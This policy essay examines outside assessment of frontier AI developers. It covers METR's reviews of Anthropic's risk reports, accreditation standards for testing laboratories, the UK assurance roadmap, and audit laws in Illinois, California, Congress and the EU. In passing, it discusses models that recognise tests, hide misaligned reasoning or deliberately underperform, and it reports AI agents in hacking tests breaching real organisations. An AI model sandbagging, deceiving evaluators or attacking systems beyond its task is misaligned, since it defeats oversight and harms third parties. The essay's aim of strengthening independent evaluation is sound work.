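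METR's estimate seems to contradict Anthropic's statements from the preceding months, though the published figures don't all measure the same thing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that its researchers were working a good deal faster thanks to AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In September Anthropic was still not claiming a sustained doubling due to AI, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

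| Source and figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report: less than 2 times | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, with its models as of 15 July |
| Anthropic's automation index, September: 26% | The share of AI research work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction, under human oversight |
| Haiku 5.5 system card: 1.7 times | The recent growth of AECI scores compared with the earlier rate |
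| METR's benchmark result: 1.9 times | The same comparison, with newer unreleased models |
| METR's overall judgement: about 2 times | How much faster models were improving at well-specified tasks in October, whatever the cause |

The automation index doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks while the slowest part of the research still depended on people. It could also save people a lot of time while leading very few tasks, since Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that more than 90% of the work involves AI at least as a collaborator.

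Anthropic's August statement covered only the effect of AI, while METR's headline figure includes every cause. If progress is twice as fast and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, total progress would have to be about 2.25 times as fast, which is above METR's central estimate but well inside its range. METR's estimate is also for October, three months after the date Anthropic used. Both organisations could therefore be right about the numbers.

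METR did disagree with how Anthropic had described its position to the public. METR had also read the private version of the August report, which, Brinsa writes, put Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration at just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

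METR has the stronger argument. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, and the public wording left out the doubt that Anthropic had expressed in private. The wording also mattered because Anthropic had promised to have certain protections in place by the time it reached 2. A developer with such a threshold has a reason to report a figure slightly below it. It would be safer to require the protections once the plausible range includes the threshold.

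### What METR found in earlier risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's own accounts of risk since 2025, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The reviews assessed the company's argument as a whole, and Anthropic usually gave METR an unredacted draft and some other private material.

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It still found several steps in Anthropic's argument weak. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's alignment tests, whose results might mean less if the model could tell it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

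The next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

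METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence since the release suggested that the model couldn't do such research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

In both cases, METR was more confident because the model was already in use. In March it cited weeks of public use without major incidents, and in May it cited a lack of public reports of automated research. This is legitimate evidence about the model, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release it. The lack of public reports is also fairly weak evidence, since such research would take place inside companies.

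These reviews were also narrower than the autumn work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied on private tests, monitoring and survey results, some of which METR had seen through other collaborations. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of its report.

By November, METR could compare the August risk report with the data from its 11-week assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had found a miscounted answer and a gap in the reasoning through document review alone, but it needed the private figures to challenge the company's estimate of its own speed.

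For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR had access to internal models at four developers and wrote private reports as well as the public one. To get all four to take part, it accepted looser terms, including each company's right to approve disclosures and to withdraw silently before giving that approval. Such terms probably make it easier to recruit companies for a first attempt. But a public assessment puts little pressure on a company to fix a problem if the company can quietly withdraw after seeing the findings.

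### What changed at Anthropic afterwards

The clearest changes after the first two reviews of 2026 were to Anthropic's documents. Each time, METR reviewed an original and a revised version, and expected the public report to end up resembling the revised one. It recommended that people read its review of the original. This was sensible, because otherwise a developer could correct its report without readers learning how weak the first argument had been.

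It is harder to tell whether Anthropic changed how it worked. In March, METR recommended a deeper study of whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests and hid misaligned reasoning. In May, it asked for better surveys and for earlier signs of progress towards automated research. Anthropic addressed partial acceleration in its August report and published its automation index in September. Both fit METR's advice, but Anthropic may have planned them anyway. The surveys seem to have improved less, since METR was still looking at quick Slack polls in October.

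After the November publications, McCandlish promised new steps on safety and security, and a report on how fast Anthropic was progressing and where it stood against its own safety policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its share sale that, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models, it has crossed its threshold. METR may not deserve all the credit for this disclosure, since Anthropic already had the data and a company about to sell shares has other reasons to disclose it. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications, and did not say whether the protections it had planned for this point were in place.

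## Accrediting assessors

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic had to trust METR because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence, but they could at least look at METR's earlier work. A hospital has less basis for trusting a favourable report from a firm it doesn't know. A list of famous clients doesn't help much, since a developer may have chosen the firm for its leniency. The hospital also lacks the experts and access to repeat the tests. In older industries, buyers in this position rely on accreditation.

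### How the chain works elsewhere

A laboratory that tests kettles gets its accreditation from a national body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States. The body publishes the laboratory's scope, which lists the tests the laboratory is competent to do and the standards that describe them. A buyer can then check whether the scope covers a test the laboratory reports.

Accreditation bodies have to meet ISO/IEC 17011, and their counterparts abroad send experts to check that they do. Bodies that pass can join mutual recognition arrangements, which let a British importer accept a Japanese laboratory's report without paying for a second test. ISO writes the standards but doesn't accredit or certify anyone.

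Mutual recognition would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than for products such as kettles, because governments care more about which country's assessors test the models. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Accreditation that every country recognises is of little use to an assessor if a government can stop it from seeing the model.

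### Approving people, tests and certifiers

Different standards apply depending on what the buyer wants to trust.

| What the buyer wants to trust | Standard and edition | Whom the accreditation covers | A possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's skill | ISO/IEC 17024 (2012) | A body that examines and certifies people | An exam for AI auditors |
| A test result | ISO/IEC 17025 (2017) | A testing or calibration laboratory | A test of a model's hacking ability |
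| An organisation's way of working | ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) | A certifier of management systems | A certificate that a developer manages AI risks in an orderly way |
| A product, process or service | ISO/IEC 17065 (2012) | A certifier of products, processes or services | A certificate for one version of a model |
| A claim | ISO/IEC 17029 (2019) | A body that validates or verifies claims | Confirmation that a developer ran the tests it described |

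ISO reviews its standards about every five years, and some of these editions are old, so a buyer should check whether newer ones have replaced them.

All five standards set general rules on matters such as impartiality, competence and complaints, and leave subject-specific requirements to other documents. ISO/IEC 17025, for example, applies to laboratories that test drinking water as well as those that test software. Before an accreditation body can use any of the five standards for frontier AI, someone has to write the exam, the test method or the criteria that a model must meet.

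ISO/IEC 17029 is the least familiar of the five but may suit AI audits best. Verifiers use it to check companies' statements about their greenhouse gas emissions. It distinguishes verification, which checks claims about what has already happened, from validation, which checks whether claims about the future are plausible. A verifier could confirm how much computing power a developer used for a training run. Validation would suit parts of a safety case, though an accreditation body would still need to know what makes a safety case good enough.

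Developers can already get a certificate for how they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for any organisation that makes or uses AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and correct what goes wrong. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. UKAS has been developing accreditation for these certifiers under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

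Readers can learn little about a model's dangerous capabilities from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the standard sets no limit on those capabilities and prescribes no test for them. If two developers tested their models' knowledge of biological weapons, and one model scored 52% and the other 90%, both developers could keep their certificates if each followed its own procedure for dealing with the score.

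A company can have a certified quality system and still sell an unsafe product, as a scandal in medicine showed. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors' visits, which concentrated on paperwork.

### A laboratory applies to test hacking ability

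Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 for a test of dangerous cyber capability. The laboratory gives a model 60 simulated company networks and reports the share that the model breaks into without human help. One developer's safety policy treats a share of 50% as dangerous.

The laboratory must first define its scope. For example, "success rate of AI models in breaking into simulated networks of up to 50 machines without live defenders, by the laboratory's own method, version 3" could be specific enough for an accreditation body to assess. "Dangerous cyber capability" would be too vague, because there is no agreement on which networks count, how well defended they are, or how much help the model may have. Since AI tests become outdated quickly, the laboratory would also want a flexible scope, which lets it update a method within agreed limits. Accreditation bodies already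 grant flexible scopes in other fields.

A laboratory that uses a standard method only has to show that it can carry the method out. If it uses its own method, it must also validate the method, meaning show that it suits its purpose, and this is the step where frontier AI assessment falls furthest short. For a hacking test, the laboratory can fairly easily show that the scoring program recognises a successful break-in, but it is much harder to show that a model with a high score could attack a real company. A chemist can check a test for lead on a sample whose lead content is already known, but nobody has a model of known hacking ability. The laboratory could compare the model's scores with those of human professionals, or with what models did in real incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but there are few such incidents.

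The laboratory also has to estimate its measurement uncertainty. Suppose the model breaks into 24 of the 60 networks, or 40%. If the networks are a random sample of those the laboratory might have built, the choice of networks contributes a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Trials with different prompts and harnesses suggest another 8 points, and disagreements over scoring another 2. If these errors are independent, the laboratory can combine them:

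√(6.3² + 8² + 2²) ≈ 10.4

Doubling this gives a result of 40%, plus or minus about 21 percentage points, at roughly 95% confidence. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to say how it took the uncertainty into account. If the laboratory passes a model only when the whole range is below 50%, the model has to score about 29% or less.

Building four times as many networks would only reduce the margin from 21 points to about 18, because most of the uncertainty comes from the prompts and harnesses. The calculation also leaves out errors that push the score in one direction. A better harness than any the laboratory tried would raise the score, and a model that recognises the test may deliberately do badly. The laboratory can't reliably estimate these errors, which may be the largest.

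Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, adds that users need to know how far results apply in their own setting, as well as how uncertain they are. A bank could not tell from a narrow margin on the simulated networks how its own network would fare against the same model.

The laboratory can do more about staff competence. It must decide what each job requires, train people, and check their work before letting them run tests alone. For example, a new tester could examine an older model whose abilities the laboratory already knows. The tester would fail if the model scored far below its usual level. The accreditation body would have a harder time, because it needs its own experts to judge the testers and would have to recruit them from the small community that does the assessments. Some would be judging competitors or former colleagues.

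Finally, the laboratory should compare its results with those of other laboratories. In many fields, an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and calculates a score for each:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted result) / standard deviation used for the comparison

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and one below −3 or above 3 means something is wrong. If the accepted result for a model is 40%, the standard deviation is 6 points and the laboratory reports 55%, the z-score is (55 − 40) / 6 = 2.5, which is a warning to look for a fault.

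An organiser could run such a comparison with an open-weight model, since every laboratory could download an identical copy. A model hosted only by its developer would be less suitable, as the developer might change it between tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software, which would make it easier to give every laboratory the same setup. But there is no regular comparison for dangerous cyber tests, no accepted result and no agreed standard deviation. With only a few laboratories taking part, a mistake they all made could also make the average wrong.

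An accreditation body could probably approve this laboratory for the narrow scope once the laboratory had hired suitable experts and arranged some comparison. It should not approve the laboratory to judge whether a model is dangerous. A developer's press release could easily present the narrow approval as the broader one, so the laboratory's report should state the scope next to the score.

### Why Britain wants to start with people

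In September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to improve the quality of AI assessors. The plan covers the whole market for AI assurance, from checks for bias in hiring software to tests of advanced models. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in that market but wrote that the quality of what they sell was unclear. It cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

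DSIT considered certifying or registering professionals, certifying assessors' processes, and accrediting assessment firms. It decided that professional credentials had the most potential in the near term. Firms could use them to show that their staff were qualified, and newcomers would have a clearer way into the work. BCS, the professional body for British computing, had already called for a register. DSIT also had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets out the skills that different security jobs require. It suggested starting with AI auditors, since auditing is relatively mature. But it thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body before the field had agreed on the necessary skills and training.

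DSIT's next option is to certify processes, such as bias audits. A certificate would give customers a better idea of what they were buying. But assessors often combine several processes to suit one client, and the relevant standards are new. DSIT also worried that a certificate could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and make it harder for a firm to change its method when a better one appears. It pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. In a 2021 survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

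Accreditation of firms comes last on DSIT's list because their services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and few standards exist to accredit firms against. DSIT called both firm accreditation and process certification promising for later, but did not set dates or say which should come first.

This order makes sense for the wider market, where a customer may have to choose between hundreds of unfamiliar firms. It fits frontier AI less well, because the people who can test a model for scheming mostly know one another, and a credential would not determine which test they should use. A code of ethics would be useful sooner, because a rule against hiding conflicts of interest doesn't depend on scientific advances.

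### What the roadmap has delivered

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS leads it, and its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for measurement. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

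- a framework of the skills that AI assurance requires
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering the people who follow it
- requirements for the information that assessors need from their clients
- recommendations on data standards, on making British credentials work abroad, and on how the profession should develop

BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* reports that the government convened the consortium for an initial year, so its outputs should be ready by about the middle of 2027. techUK, the technology trade association that leads the consortium's industry advisers, described the outputs in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* as groundwork for a future certification scheme. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* reported that work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements was under way, and that the sector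 still had "no agreed competency framework" and no professional body to uphold standards. A later techUK paper, *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, calls delivery of the roadmap "well underway" but names no finished code or framework.

The £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund has mainly produced a new institution, the Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which the government announced in January 2026. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre forms part of the fund. The award notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before VAT, for an estimated four years from April 2026. DSIT awarded it to NPL without a competition.

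If all that money comes from the fund, only about £500,000 is left for anyone else. DSIT hasn't said that it does, and with VAT the contract comes to £12.6 million, more than the whole fund. The roadmap set the first round of applications for spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in its AI policy database, lists the fund as active but names no awards. NPL may pass some money on, since it promised news of "future funding and support opportunities" in *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*.

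The centre held a call for evidence in the autumn to help decide which testing problems to tackle first, and scheduled its official launch for 10 November. Its programme includes defining what a test measures and quantifying uncertainty, two of the hardest steps for the laboratory in the example. NPL says the centre will also help companies develop and pilot assurance tools. Its budget of roughly £2.6 million a year is small for that work, but measurement experts who don't sell assessments would be well placed to organise comparisons between laboratories.

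By late 2026, the roadmap had produced a consortium and a measurement centre, but no credential for assessors and no accredited test of a frontier model. That is slow compared with AI development, but not compared with how other professions developed. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit had already looked to certification schemes in other fields for guidance in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023).

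### Credentials people can get now

Several organisations already offer qualifications in AI governance or auditing. DSIT mentions a certificate in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a BCS certificate in building AI ethically, and a practical course for internal auditors. In 2025, ISACA, an association for IT auditors, launched the Advanced in AI Audit credential for people who hold a recognised audit qualification.

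DSIT found it difficult to judge the quality of existing certifications, and wrote that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. That doesn't rule out accreditation by a foreign body such as ANAB. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and often of little practical use.

None of these credentials seems to cover testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. They can show that the holder understands risk management, the law or the ethics of AI, which is useful for checking whether a developer kept its promises. But they give no evidence that the holder can get a model to perform at its best or notice when it is sandbagging.

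A credential for frontier assessors would need a practical exam. The examiners could train a model to do badly unless the tester uses the right approach, so that it solves, say, 20% of the tasks with simple prompts and 60% with skilled ones. A candidate who reported 20% and called the model safe would fail. The examiners would need new models for each exam, because candidates would soon tell each other which approach works. The credential should also expire after perhaps a year, because the skills go out of date quickly.

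### A body to oversee the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It is a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, appoints its board and must approve its rules. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

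The AI version would also be a non-profit whose standards need final government approval. Brundage and colleagues hope this would give it public authority while letting it change its rules as fast as the industry changes. It could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues would have the evaluation field set up the accreditation programme itself, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. For example, a small group might qualify for limited-assurance audits with an endorsement in hacking, while a consortium with more staff and better security might qualify for deeper audits. A group with no biologists could then do useful work without claiming competence in biology. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how many audits take place and how good they are. This analysis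 could start before any law passed.

The PCAOB's record gives reasons for and against copying it. In 2023, its inspectors found serious shortcomings in 46% of the audits they reviewed. They choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure still suggests that an overseer can find a lot of poor work, and also that two decades of oversight haven't eliminated it.

KPMG also hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. It used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on staff exams. A frontier AI overseer would be at greater risk of such leaks, because inspectors, assessors and developers would all come from the same small community. It would need long cooling-off periods, and it should choose which audits to review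 shortly before each review.

An AI overseer would also have fewer rules to apply than the PCAOB, whose inspectors can compare an audit with detailed accounting and auditing standards. Two good AI assessors may disagree about how to test for scheming. At first, the overseer could check whether assessors kept proper records, disclosed conflicts of interest and ran the tests they described. It would also need to read unredacted reports, which the public can't do, and this alone would make it valuable in a case like METR's assessment of Anthropic.

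### Whether to start now

No accreditation body seems to accredit assessors for frontier AI risks yet. UKAS's announced work on AI management systems covers the people who certify a developer's procedures. DSIT described existing accreditation efforts as limited in scope. When Brundage and colleagues proposed their programme in January 2026, it did not yet exist. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri were still writing about what UKAS could do.

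Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that test AI used in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. UKAS could then approve the firms that meet them, which would give government buyers a list of suppliers. The institute probably knows more about testing frontier models than any other British public body, but it also carries out assessments, so it would be helping to set rules for organisations that do similar work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

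The best reason to start accrediting assessors early is that customers and governments already rely on assessments. Without a minimum standard, a developer can hire anybody and call the result independent. Accreditation could also help assessors get access, because a developer would find it harder to refuse a group whose security an accreditation body had examined.

The main argument for delaying accreditation is that the methods are immature. If an accreditation body approved a laboratory today for "frontier AI safety", the public would trust the mark more than the tests justify. The first standards would also draw heavily on what today's assessors do, and could shut out a newcomer with a better method. The work of applying could leave the field with fewer small specialists and more firms that are good at paperwork. If an application takes half of one person's time for a year, it uses about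 8% of a six-person group's labour but almost none of a large consultancy's.

These are good arguments against broad accreditation, but they don't apply equally to everything an assessor does. Accreditation bodies already know how to check security, record-keeping and impartiality, and an assessor that fails on these is unfit to work inside a developer whatever its methods. The bodies could start by accrediting assessors on these three points, then add narrow tests, such as the simulated network attacks, as laboratories validate them. Small groups could get help with the fees, and nobody should need accreditation to do research on public models. Each accreditation should name the test and its version and expire within about a year, so that a laboratory that earned it by testing 2026 models can't use it to sell tests of 2028 models.

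## Laws and pledges that call for outside assessors

From 2028, Illinois will require some developers to hire an outside assessor for an annual audit, whether or not anyone has accredited assessors by then. California has passed two laws on what makes a good assessor but doesn't require developers to hire one. A bill in Congress would set standards for assessors and require developers to hire them nationwide. Developers have also made their own pledges.

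### Illinois: an audit every year

The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must also hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the thresholds, whichever is later.

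The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act doesn't require a licence, an exam or a minimum number of experts, so an accountancy firm that once hired a consultant in the field could argue that it qualifies.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that has other contracts with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, could do the audit.

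Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. For security, the developer may require them to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Their report must describe the developer's internal controls, any important failure to comply, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it and justify each redaction. The state receives the same redacted version, and the Act doesn't require the developer to show officials the redacted parts.

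A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first fine could be smaller than the auditor's bill. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The law's main weakness is that the audit checks a developer's compliance with rules that the developer largely writes itself. For example, a developer whose safety policy treated a score of 60% on its biology test as dangerous could raise that threshold to 90%, publish a justification within 30 days, and release a model that scores 75%. An auditor might strongly disagree with the new threshold and still have to report that the developer complied.

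Auditors might also have to examine developers' public statements, because the audit covers a whole section of the Act and that section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For example, an auditor might have to examine Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, which METR thought understated the acceleration. The developer would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

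The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois Act as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. According to DLA Piper (2026), no other American AI law requires an outside audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless groups the Act with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as laws built on the same template. The Illinois version requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and summarise how far they were involved in assessing each new model. Without the audit requirement, a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that it used no outside assessors. The New York and Illinois laws both rule out private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini, so only the state can enforce them.

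### California: criteria and a register

California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 tells the Government Operations Agency to decide, by 1 January 2028, how an auditor can become a designated "independent verification organisation". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), such an organisation must have shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measurements and methods for doing so. The agency also has to consider whether the organisation has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. The organisation may charge that company market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the findings.

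Applicants will propose benchmarks and methods, and the agency will judge them against criteria that it develops from existing standards, with help from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft provided for audits against a state "advanced safety standard", but the enacted law contains no such standard.

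Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation, and hiring one doesn't shield them from lawsuits, as it would under the Fathom plan on which the idea is based. In a case about harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards would be relevant but not conclusive. That gives developers some reason to buy an audit, though probably not a strong one.

AB 1405 creates the register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A test of whether a model can break into a network would probably fall outside the definition.

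To register, auditors must list their accreditations, the standards they apply and the California laws under which they audit. This information should help developers find auditors who specialize in frontier AI. Auditors don't have to pass an exam, so registration shows only that they supplied the information. The state must publish a notice that it doesn't endorse anyone on the list.

The rules on auditors' conduct are stricter than those on who can become an auditor. An auditor can't assess work that it designed, which would prevent a repeat of Arthur Andersen's double role at Enron. Its staff can't negotiate for a job with the company during an audit, and a former employee who had significant responsibility for the subject has to wait 12 months before auditing it. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. This reporting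 rule would be useful in every law in this section because it makes a shallow audit easier to recognise.

Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules count as meeting the standards of independence and competence. Those rules require competence but were not written with frontier models in mind. If an auditor breaks the law, the state can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to correct the violation, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints about accountants go to their licensing board.

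The state's expert group could fill some of the gaps. Besides advising on standards for an adequate audit, it is due to say in November 2026 whether California should require the most advanced developers to have assessors working inside them. Neither of the new laws requires this.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It went to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu called for a committee vote.

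The bill contains two duties. The first covers developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the past 36 months. Within a year of the bill becoming law, they would have to hire a third party to audit whether they follow their own frameworks. The terms are nearly the same as in Illinois, including the loose definition of competence.

The second duty would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would continuously judge whether their frameworks and practices are good enough. This would close the gap in the Illinois law, because the verifier could object to a danger threshold of 90%.

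A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. Applicants would have to be independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out their methods, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

The bill allows a developer to use or release a model if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which will be very hard to judge. A one-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, while a one-in-1,000 chance amounts to 1,000. No current test can reliably distinguish these probabilities, and the verifier would also have to estimate benefits such as faster drug discovery. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the same developer should pass.

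At least every six months, a verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer version first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to judge the answer. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Officials could read the unredacted report and check whether the public version redacted too much. Violations would cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

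Verifiers would lose their licences if their methods became obsolete, or if they failed to point out inadequate protections at developers they had approved. The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment to check a verifier's findings. This partly answers the objection that a government licensing private assessors can't tell which ones are careless until a catastrophe happens. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. That protection might attract firms that would otherwise fear ruin, but losing the licence would then be the main penalty for bad work.

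Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which helped draft the bill, makes the same argument. They are right, because tests quickly become outdated as models improve, but the bill leaves the difficult decisions to the Under Secretary, who would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules.

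If the bill passes, it could also replace the Illinois audit before it starts. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new audit, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on AI developers.

### The European code

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

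The code excuses a developer from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer starts looking early, for example with a public call, but fails to find anyone qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

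Qualified evaluators must have significant expertise in the particular risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security. They must also agree to protect confidential information. This definition fits the needs of frontier assessment better than Illinois's does. A firm that knows AI but not biology wouldn't qualify to test for biological risks.

The second exception is reasonable while assessors are scarce, but a developer could abuse it. It might offer a low fee, a few days of access and no right to publish, then report that no qualified evaluator had come forward. Publishing the terms of the call and the number of applicants would make this harder. NPR summarises the European position as a recommendation to use outside evaluators, which is fair for developers that haven't signed.

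### The promises of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking hacking tests attacked real businesses and government websites. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations.

In a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of advanced models and committed the company to having independent assessors work inside it. Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges set no minimum qualifications for assessors and no penalty for breaking them, and the agreements that followed gave assessors quite different amounts of access.

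Companies commit to less under the White House accord of 29 September. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page document, in which companies say they will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The "or" means that a company could hire a consultancy to review its paperwork and never let an outsider test a model. CNBC reports that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

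Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that medium-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade developers to follow the state's safety guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks it will be very hard to create an international framework before the United States has its own. His doubt seems justified, since all the companies that signed the White House accord are American.

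### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Duty | Assessor's qualification | Independence | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Demonstrated competence; experience of using frontier safety experts | No financial interest either way; no pay tied to results | Redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
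| New York RAISE Act | No audit duty | None | None | No audit report | None for lack of an audit |
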